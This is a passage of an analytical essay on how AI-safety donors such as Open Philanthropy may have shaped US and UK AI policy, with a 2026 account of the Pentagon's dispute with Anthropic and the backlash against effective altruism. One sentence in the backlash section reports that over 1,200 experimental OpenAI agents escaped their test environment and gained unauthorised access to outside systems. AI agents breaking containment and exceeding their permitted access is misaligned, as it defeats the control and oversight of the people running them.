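On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They asked how the institute would award money and requested a briefing, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), published by Valerie Foushee's office. Federal agencies normally award research grants after a public call for proposals, and the members wanted NIST to choose recipients openly and on scientific merit. Neither this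 account of the letter nor Nextgov's, *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, names RAND.

The members also wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from outside experts. They said that researchers disagreed about basic definitions and that good tests might take years to develop. Nextgov reports that the members did not want to fund invalid test methods or research that companies kept secret.

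The criticism that AI safety research is self-referential has some merit, because the same few people have assessed, funded and led so many of the field's organisations. It applies less to RAND than to newer and smaller groups, because RAND has a formal system for reviewing its research. But even a good review system would not resolve the complaint about competition, because other qualified groups would have had no chance to apply if NIST had already picked RAND.

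The letter also shows that access to politicians does not guarantee their agreement. Matheny and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, had both testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Six months later, the committee's leaders publicly doubted the quality of the research.

NIST confirmed receiving the letter. On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models, though AIPressRoom reports that it was unclear whether this was a response to the letter. It is also unclear whether RAND ever received the award.

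Three of the six members, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, still supported the institute. In February 2024 they joined other representatives in asking for another $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens's office. Two months later, Paul Christiano's appointment to the institute brought it closer to the field the letter had criticised.

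The planned award is weak evidence of influence by RAND or its donors. An agency can choose RAND for its decades of experience with federal research, and no record shows RAND or Open Philanthropy lobbying for the money. NIST's internal correspondence from autumn 2023 would show who first suggested RAND and whether officials considered anyone else.

### Britain's turn to frontier AI in 2023

In March 2023 the British government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, without new laws. By November it had hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced models, known as frontier AI, and founded a state institute to test them.

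Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the main choices in the spring. In April his government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak responded that the government was looking very carefully at the danger, and on 7 June he announced the summit.

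The Center for AI Safety may well have influenced Sunak, since he made his announcement only eight days after its statement. But the statement carried weight mainly because famous scientists and the heads of all three companies had signed it, and Sunak had met those heads the week before it came out. He also had a political reason to act, because he wanted Britain to lead in a new field after it left the European Union.

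Funded groups had formal roles by September. Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board, as did Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The taskforce also chose the Center for AI Safety and the testing team that became METR as partners. The advisory board put people from Open Philanthropy's grantees in direct contact with the head of GCHQ, but there is no sign that the agency paid them.

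Most of the people running the policy did not come from funded groups, so Sunak could hear about extreme risks from people who did not need grants. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce from June, was a technology investor. He had invested in Anthropic, and that April he had warned in the Financial Times against a race to build "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, who co-founded a company that backs start-ups, helped lead preparations for the summit, and Henry de Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser.

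The funded groups may have had more effect on the government's vocabulary and methods. In July, a paper co-written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another Open Philanthropy grantee, proposed ways to regulate "frontier AI". In September, the taskforce added "frontier" to its name. The leading companies also used the word and formed a Frontier Model Forum in July, so the government could have taken it from them or from the researchers.

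Sunak announced in late October that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. Trade unions and campaigners complained that the government had listened too much to technology companies and neglected harms that AI was already causing. The funded experts probably had more influence on how the institute would test models than on whether Britain would create it.

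### Ranking the four decisions

The evidence is strongest for the executive order. RAND accepts that it sent the White House recommendations, so the dispute is only about how much of the order it drafted. Alstott's testimony also shows what at least one RAND researcher wanted before Biden signed the order.

The chip controls come second when decisions are ranked by how directly the evidence ties a funded group to them. The people from CSET were government officials by then, and their link to Open Philanthropy's money was through their earlier research and jobs. They probably changed that decision more than RAND changed the order, so a ranking by likely effect would put the chip controls first.

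Britain ranks third because the advisory roles are well documented, but most began after Sunak had announced the summit. NIST's planned award ranks fourth because RAND's expected benefit from the decision does not show that RAND influenced it. The November 2026 chip rule would rank below all four because its only known link to the funded groups is that they wanted something similar.

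## Does the money change what recipients say, or does it go to people who already agree?

Donors to AI safety and the groups they fund mostly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This may be because donors fund people who already hold their views (selection) or because the money changes what recipients say or do (influence). For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group with a long public record, the evidence clearly favours selection. Influence on the field as a whole is harder to rule out, because one funder supplies so much of the money that groups have good reason to guess what it wants.

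### How to tell selection from influence

Suppose a foundation that fears AI gives money to ten think tanks, and a year later all ten publish warnings about AI. The foundation may have picked think tanks that were already worried, or ones that had no opinion and then adopted the foundation's view. Both explanations predict the same warnings, so only other evidence can show which is correct.

| Evidence | Suggests selection | Suggests influence |
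|---|---|---|
| Positions before the grant | The recipient already held the view | The recipient held a different view, or none |
| Changes after the grant | No change, or a move away from the donor's view | A move towards the donor's view soon after payment |
| Comparison with unfunded groups | Similar groups without the money say the same | Only funded groups say it |
| Written conditions | The recipient chooses its subjects and conclusions | The donor can approve or block the work |
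| Refusal or end of funding | The recipient carries on as before | The recipient drops the view or the subject |

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. A group may change its mind because AI has changed, and a group that loses a grant may keep its views in the hope of finding a similar donor. CSET has no pre-grant views to compare with its later ones, because Open Philanthropy paid to create it. Written grant conditions are hard to check, since Open Philanthropy says only that it may publish its contracts. Richard Danzig's case is easier to judge, because he had drafted his warning about pursuing technological superiority before Open Philanthropy paid to promote it.

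### A recipient that changed the funder's mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of an AI more capable than humans at any mental task. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that in 2005 it began working instead to counter the dangers of such an AI, after its staff realised that one might wipe out humanity.

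In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend a grant to MIRI. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), he already agreed with many of MIRI's most controversial views. But he doubted that it could achieve much, partly because few people with relevant knowledge endorsed it. Open Philanthropy reversed this judgement in 2015, after Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the necessary expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than MIRI's staff and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Open Philanthropy directed $14 million to MIRI between 2016 and 2023.

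Karnofsky said that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped change his mind. Campos and Schiff point out that the book drew largely on ideas from MIRI and from Bostrom's own institute at Oxford. The funder had therefore encountered MIRI's ideas several years before it gave MIRI money.

The grants do not seem to have moved MIRI's views towards Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky and two researchers close to him, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems of making it safe were less hopeless than MIRI believed. Yudkowsky never accepted this, and by 2023 he wanted to halt advanced AI development. By 2024 MIRI could reportedly no longer get funding from Open Philanthropy, but Yudkowsky still argued that anyone who built a superintelligence would kill everyone.

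People who did not need grants have reached similar conclusions. Geoffrey Hinton, a highly respected computer scientist, left Google in 2023 because he was increasingly worried about AI's risks.

MIRI may not be typical. It had other donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, and a leader who cared little about pleasing people. A younger organisation with staff to pay and only one donor would find it harder to resist pressure from that donor. The money may also have made MIRI bigger and better known without changing its opinions.

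### What studies of other donors have found

The best statistical evidence on whether gifts affect what nonprofits tell the government comes from corporate giving. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched public comments on proposed federal regulations from 2003 to 2016 with grants by the foundations of large American companies. In the year after a gift, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same regulation as its donor. Its comments were also closer in content to the donor's than other nonprofits' comments were, and the two generally did not take opposing positions.

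Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years, so lasting agreement between the two cannot explain a rise in agreement just after a gift. A company might still notice that a nonprofit agrees with it about this year's regulation and give it money to comment. The researchers cannot exclude this, though they point out that it would take very precise targeting.

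This method would be hard to use on AI safety grants. A foundation's staff may take no public position on a regulation, which leaves nothing to compare with its grantees' comments. Open Philanthropy's grants often lasted for years, so there may be no clear periods before and after funding to compare. Companies usually have more to gain from a particular rule than a foundation does, although Moskovitz's Anthropic shares weaken that distinction. The study's main lesson for AI safety is that a nonprofit's public activity can follow its donors' interests quite quickly.

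Even among companies, most giving probably has non-political purposes. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, an earlier study of large companies' foundations by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That estimate doesn't measure how recipients respond.

*No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of research on nuclear weapons policy, is more relevant to RAND and CNAS. It examined 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks, including RAND. All of them took money from companies that help make nuclear weapons (58%), governments whose security policy relies on such weapons (91%), or both. The government category is broad. It includes every NATO member and Japan, so a modest grant from Norway's foreign ministry would count.

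The interviews are more revealing. The researchers spoke to nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One said pressure from a funder had ended a research project. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future".

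Direct censorship was rare. According to the study, self-censorship is more common, but donors have their greatest effect through "perspective filtering", which means deciding who gets paid to speak. The analysts disagreed about whether having many donors helps. One felt that donors with conflicting interests pushed reports towards bland consensus, while another thought they gave researchers more freedom. CNAS has more than a hundred donors, so it could experience both effects.

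Thirteen interviews cannot show how common self-censorship is, and the researchers chose the interviewees to learn how donors exert influence, not how often. They also had no unfunded think tanks for comparison and left out donors who favour disarmament. Still, an analyst who needs a grant renewed has a reason to self-censor, whether the donor is an arms manufacturer or a philanthropist worried about human extinction.

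### AI safety as a funded community

In the best-known sociological study of the field, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruitment and research support each other. For example, a computer science student might join a reading group, find the forums, choose a career based on what people say there, and then read new research on the same sites.

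Donors can pay for every stage in the spread of shared beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues cite the FTX Future Fund, whose 2022 grants strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI. Their study describes how this spread happens but has no comparison group to show what the same people would have believed without the grants.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which discusses their findings, says the community relies on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. It recommends that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

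Much of this culture is older than the large grants. Campos and Schiff partly attribute the "near-monoculture" to the rationalists, an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Open Philanthropy began its AI programme around 2016 and greatly expanded a close-knit group that already had settled habits of thought, so its money mostly went to people who already agreed with it. By 2023, when its grants to the field had reached $330 million, it was also helping to decide which parts of the group grew fastest.

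Funding can also keep people out of AI safety. Taillandier and colleagues drew on 46 interviews about effective altruism and related movements between 2016 and 2021, and 15 more on AI safety. One computer science professor avoided AI safety because he expected to lose his funding and have to support fewer students. A computer science graduate student took it up after thinking about the moral importance of future people. The professor's account suggests that ordinary academic funders can narrow research too, and that money from AI safety donors may let some researchers follow interests they already have.

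### Can one funder narrow a field without giving orders?

A dominant funder can move a field's average opinion towards its own over ten years without telling anyone what to say, even if no individual changes their mind. Groups it likes can hire, and they tend to hire people the funder will trust, while groups it doesn't like shrink or close. The surviving groups learn which kinds of proposal succeed and stop writing the other kinds.

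AI safety is especially exposed to this because its results are hard to measure. A malaria charity that disagrees with its donor can point to the deaths it has prevented. As Campos and Schiff explain, nobody can count the AI catastrophes that did not happen, so grantmakers use indirect signs of success, which depend on their own theories about where the danger lies. An AI safety group that rejects the funder's theory may therefore look ineffective by the funder's standards.

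Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, made a detailed complaint of this kind in 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not say anything controversial or embarrass Moskovitz, and that it would never say so, but groups that missed the hint would lose their funding. He also had the impression that FAR.AI had resented pressure to train new researchers instead of doing the intellectual work it considered important. That would clearly be influence, but he offered no documents and described parts of his account as speculation. His own organisation could not get Open Philanthropy's money, so he had a grievance as well as inside knowledge.

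Another critic in the movement, who was more tolerant of political caution, complained that people around Open Philanthropy felt they had to check with others before speaking or acting. The critic thought the funder had restrained several attempts to explain AI's dangers plainly to policymakers, though less so over time. The critic also doubted that a group very close to the funder would have produced the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. But Open Philanthropy had awarded the Center $5.16 million six months before the statement, so its money did not prevent the kind of blunt public warning the critic wanted.

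In 2024 Good Ventures said it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Habryka argued that policy groups learned from this to keep away from the political right. Muehlhauser replied that he regularly recommended such projects to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Horizon, one of the funder's main policy grantees, has placed more fellows in Republican offices than in Democratic ones, which is inconsistent with a general fear of working with the right.

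Muehlhauser answered the wider complaints in late 2024. He wrote that:

- the funder turned down most proposals for many reasons, and outsiders usually guessed the reasons wrongly;
- his team spent almost no time promoting particular policies, and its grantees often argued for opposite ones;
- it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic assumptions, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all;
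- grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies and proposed rules that nearly all of those companies opposed.

Muehlhauser later shared a colleague's list of public criticisms of AI companies by the funder's staff and grantees. Habryka questioned two of the names. Muehlhauser replied that the funder had supported one person's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, but acknowledged that the list wrongly included two journalists whose publication had never received the funder's money.

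Muehlhauser's reply is good evidence that recipients can disagree with the funder and keep their grants. It is weaker evidence about groups that never applied, or that softened a proposal before sending it, because there is no public record of their caution. Both sides also describe private conversations that outsiders cannot check. The pressure Habryka describes is plausible, but the public evidence does not show how strong it was.

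Coefficient Giving has argued that other donors could correct its "blind spots". It admits that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable. A smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already supporting some of that research independently. The delay shows how a dominant funder can do harm by accident, since a field with one main donor has to wait for that donor to act.

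Many of the funder's leading grantees now want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. This limit protects them, but if a group will accept no more from Good Ventures than it gets from others, each dollar from others lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. Groups that refuse the money entirely can also make the field more dependent on it. Habryka thought that METR and the Alignment Research Center, by avoiding Open Philanthropy's money, had taken a large share of other donors' money, leaving less for everyone else.

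More donors would not necessarily bring more varied opinions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a new institution to watch for AI systems escaping human control. It recommends philanthropic funding because philanthropists can be independent of AI companies, but warns that those who fund AI safety share assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk. These assumptions could affect what the institution looks for and how it presents its findings.

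### Is amplification a kind of influence?

Defenders of the grants can accept that donors choose people who agree with them and still deny that this is improper. On this view, Danzig, MIRI's staff and RAND's experts had already formed their opinions, and paying for their expert advice in a neglected field corrupted nobody. The money let them write more, hire assistants and travel to Washington, and officials remained free to ignore them.

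This is a good defence of the experts' honesty, but it does not show that the money had no effect on policy. Officials have limited time and congressional hearings have few seats. If one side of an argument can afford 20 researchers and the other two, officials will hear more from the first side even if all 22 are sincere. Open Philanthropy wanted to affect policy when it paid to create CSET.

Bertrand and colleagues also point out that regulators take a nonprofit's decision to comment as a sign that somebody other than the company cares about the issue. If the company's gift made the comment possible, regulators who don't know about the gift will give the comment too much weight, even if every word is honest. Officials can allow for the gift if they know about it. This matters for CSET, CNAS and RAND, which share a donor.

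Amplification therefore influences the audience, though not the speaker. A voter may reasonably care more about the audience, because it includes the officials who make policy. But amplification works only if the audience is receptive, and rivals can be heard too. Research on AI's present harms, such as discrimination and opaque decisions, comes largely from a different community. Campos and Schiff find that government AI strategies very commonly discuss these subjects at length.

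### Do security agencies change the safety groups?

Groups that want defence and intelligence officials to listen may also adopt those officials' priorities. In a related charge about companies, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI's present harms, accuses the effective altruism movement of driving AI research into a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety (*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, 2022).

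Ahmed extends this kind of criticism to states. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she argues that much of AI safety is rooted in American hostility towards China and the fear that an authoritarian rival will build human-level AI first. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* explains the wider concern that familiar stories about AI, including that of a geopolitical race, help determine what research governments fund.

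The legal paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives a reason to worry about this story. It argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security turns ordinary policy choices that could have several reasonable answers into questions of national survival, and so makes regulation look like surrender. Its examples come largely from politicians and AI companies, including Google's response to the White House's request for advice on AI policy. Safety groups may have helped make the national security argument respectable, but companies that dislike regulation have their own reasons to use it.

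Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 against a single-minded pursuit of superiority. Muehlhauser has since named the 2022 chip controls, which were meant to preserve a large American lead, as arguably among the most concrete progress on AI's worst risks. This looks like a move towards the security agencies' view, though the controls could also serve safety by limiting who can train the most powerful models. Research published after CSET opened had shown how much progress depends on computing power, so the change in emphasis may reflect new evidence, the influence of new associates, or both.

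Selection could explain much of CSET's interest in China too. Its founding staff included a former CIA officer who had specialised in Chinese technology, so the interest could have come from its staff rather than from later contact with the Pentagon. As a rough comparison, technical groups without known defence clients, such as METR and Redwood Research, mainly study the behaviour of AI models rather than competition between states. But these groups set out to do technical work, so the difference does not show that defence ties changed any group's interests.

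For RAND, defence money is the more obvious source of pressure. The Quincy Institute calculates that the US government has given RAND $1.4 billion since 2019, more than 20 times the $59.4 million in Open Philanthropy gifts on record. In the interviews about nuclear weapons research, interviewees also said that some governments use future funding to discourage criticism. Nobody has published comparable interviews with analysts at AI think tanks. For CNAS, by contrast, the Quincy Institute counts $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors, less than half of what Open Philanthropy has directed to it, though the two figures may cover different periods.

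The case for engagement is that armed forces will use AI whether or not safety researchers help them. People who understand how AI fails can press for better testing, warn commanders against relying on it too much, and help rival states agree on precautions. Open Philanthropy funded a CNAS working group with Russian and Chinese experts for that last purpose, which is hard to describe as preparation for a race. Coefficient Giving counts among its successes research at CNAS and RAND on protecting AI models from theft and on controls built into chips. Such work makes AI harder to misuse and also helps the United States keep its technology from China.

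*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) disputes the assumption that AI safety researchers would raise military standards. Engineers who build weapons and aircraft have long had strict methods for checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The paper argues that AI safety researchers have borrowed these engineers' terms, including "safety cases" and "red-teaming", but demand much weaker proof. It also argues that talk of an arms race with China helps to justify these weaker standards, which could leave American forces with less reliable equipment than before.

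The two sides therefore disagree about whether the new methods would add to the old ones or replace them. The system will probably be safer if a military buyer requires the traditional checks and also attacks the model to find its weaknesses, but the critics are right if the buyer accepts this testing in place of the checks. Military test plans and acceptance records would show which is happening, but most are not public.

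## Why did the Pentagon and the White House turn against effective altruism in 2026?

The Pentagon's quarrel with effective altruism grew out of a contract dispute with Anthropic, an AI company with old ties to the movement. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for every lawful purpose. The White House turned against the movement that September, when regulation began to look likely and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Officials then attacked effective altruism by name. Over the same months the government expanded its own checks on AI models, so it was still interested in the risks despite its hostility to the donors.

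### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied Claude to defence agencies since late 2024. It had loosened its terms for them but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises an appeals court's account of the dispute.

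| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives him three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
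| 26 March | A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocks one of two designations for the time being |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other |
| Late August | The California court rules for Anthropic again |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation before it, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

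A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. Hegseth designated Anthropic twice, under different laws. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, it had to challenge the designations in different courts, which is why it could win in California and lose in Washington.

The two courts also interpreted the same events very differently. The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in breach of the First Amendment and had denied it a proper chance to respond. It doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after the designation. The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain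 risk’ designation* (2026) had already described the Washington judges in April as far more sympathetic to the government.

Other technology companies have reason to worry about the September ruling. The industry association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic made a similar complaint in its petition, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

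The designation may not survive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November), Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

No philanthropic donor or grantee was a party to this dispute, and a supplier with no link to effective altruism could have had the same one by insisting on the same limits. But Hegseth blamed the movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him accusing it of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". He was very probably referring to Anthropic's refusal, because no other organisation tied to the movement was setting conditions on the military.

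### From a resignation to a campaign

The wider campaign followed alarming news about AI that summer. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A week later about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to slow the automation of AI research.

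On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. *Washington wakes to the politics of doom* (Tharp, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts had 173 million views within about two weeks. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk then supported finding ways to control the pace of development.

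Trump replied on 14 September, at an event with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, and called the idea a hoax. At about the same time, a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI czar and still advised him, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

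By 17 September this was recognisably a campaign. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The following week a memo attacking the movement circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The memo is good evidence of what Trump's allies wanted him to hear, but it was not a statement of government policy.

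### The administration's case and the replies

Officials and their allies claim that donors linked to effective altruism have paid for an organised network that exaggerates the danger of AI. They say the network's proposals would help Anthropic, and would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Officials mention this last consequence most.

The memo makes the first claim most bluntly, alleging that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". It lists Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their ties "The Anthropic knot". Some of those ties are real. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, and Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once led it. But the memo overstates Amodei's role by placing him at the movement's foundation. Forlini traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers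 Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

Political dislike, which would have existed without any AI grants, also made the movement a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left. The memo accuses it of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to members' interest in animal welfare. One source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation". Senior officials had earlier advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump, on the grounds that "Dario's a little too weird".

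Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has said much the same. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". These replies do not address Anthropic's funding. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among the company's early employees and funders.

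A better reply to the charge of favouritism is that Anthropic's competitors asked for much the same thing. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development in September. Hassabis's support is weaker evidence, because Google owns part of Anthropic as well as competing with it, but Altman and Musk run rival companies. Large companies might all gain from rules that burden smaller ones, but that would be a complaint about the industry rather than one company's donors.

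The argument about China depends on the kind of slowdown. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would very probably narrow the gap. But Trump also rejected an international slowdown, which would bind both countries if each could check that the other was complying. The disagreement is over whether such checks are possible and whether the danger is great enough to justify trying, and knowing who funds the advocates does not help answer either question.

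The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini suggests that anti-AI feeling grew after the campaign began. She also reports a suspicion that opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit a much more widely shared worry about AI.

### What is in the $43 billion?

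The most quoted number against the donors comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, published by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a "$43 billion pipeline" of money from effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic. The total combines $5.9 billion already given with $37.8 billion promised, so about 86% of it has not been spent.

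| Part of the total | Amount | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by Coefficient Giving | $3.9 billion | Roughly $850 million by the end of 2025 |
| Other money already given | About $2 billion | Unknown; several donors and causes, probably including political donations |
| Pledges | $37.8 billion | Not yet decided |

The $850 million is an estimate from the funder's own figures: $330 million for the field by 2023, $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The last two may leave out some policy grants. Even so, AI probably accounts for only about a fifth of the $3.9 billion, though its share is now rising fast. Much of the rest went to global health, and some to farm animals and other causes unrelated to AI policy. The $850 million is about 2% of the $43 billion.

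Coefficient Giving puts its total giving at about $7 billion, so the Bull Moose Project has not exaggerated the funder's size. But it wrongly treats every grant as part of a single lobbying effort, when some of the money goes to bed nets and vaccines.

The pledges seem to consist almost entirely of promises by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. On Forbes's estimate of their shares, those promises were worth about $38 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation, very close to the Bull Moose Project's figure. They would be worth about $176 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading in November. Because the total can more than quadruple in nine months, it reflects Anthropic's share price more than political influence.

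The pledges are still important. If even a tenth of the November figure went to AI policy, it would be many times what Open Philanthropy ever gave to think tanks, though the co-founders have not committed to any such split.

The Bull Moose Project also counts more than $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. It attributes $135 million of this to Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, and says none of it went to Republicans. It also includes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings among the network's funders. Both are wealthy Democratic donors with many interests besides AI, so the percentage shows the donors' party loyalties much more clearly than how much anyone spent to promote AI safety.

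### Checking the other reports

Other groups that oppose AI regulation have published reports on the same network. These reports are advocacy, but many of their facts come from public records that readers can check.

The Foundation for Freedom Online claims that investors in AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess those laboratories. This is true in at least one case. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund is one of the donors to METR, which tests Anthropic's models. METR bans donations from AI companies and their executives, but the ban evidently does not cover a fund financed by an investor.

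The report is less convincing about people. It accuses Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to an OpenAI grant programme, of having lobbied to censor Trump on Facebook. But it also says he proposed alternatives to simply restoring or banning Trump's account, such as delaying Trump's posts and limiting how often he could post. Facebook had banned Trump at the time, so some of these alternatives would have let him say more.

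Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for an AI slowdown. His article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Part of his evidence is that Steven Adler, a leader of one of the two nonprofits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, donated to a super PAC. The super PAC gets most of its money from Public First Action, which Wang describes as mainly funded by Anthropic.

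Anthropic gave the money on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. If the group complied, the gift could have helped the super PAC only by freeing up other donors' money. The connection Wang draws is therefore weaker than he suggests, though it still has some merit.

Other links in the article are even weaker. Wang notes that Longview Philanthropy, where Adler's colleague Page Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley took the post. Wang also connects Encode AI, the other nonprofit, to the movement through its donors, though its founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies. No donor arranged the event that started the sequence, since the escaped agents belonged to OpenAI. The nonprofits clearly organised support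 for the letter, as advocacy groups do after an accident in any industry.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a similar accusation against Humans First, a campaign group whose founders worked at the Center for AI Safety. It reports that the Center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. About $7 million of that came from two grants, of $5.16 million and $1.87 million. The article does not mention that Open Philanthropy called the second an "exit grant", which suggests that it was withdrawing from the Center rather than using it to build influence on the political right.

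The Dossier also concedes that the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who signed a declaration connected to the campaign, may sincerely hold their views on AI. It says the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Even this hostile account describes donors finding people who already agreed with them.

### Who pays for the backlash?

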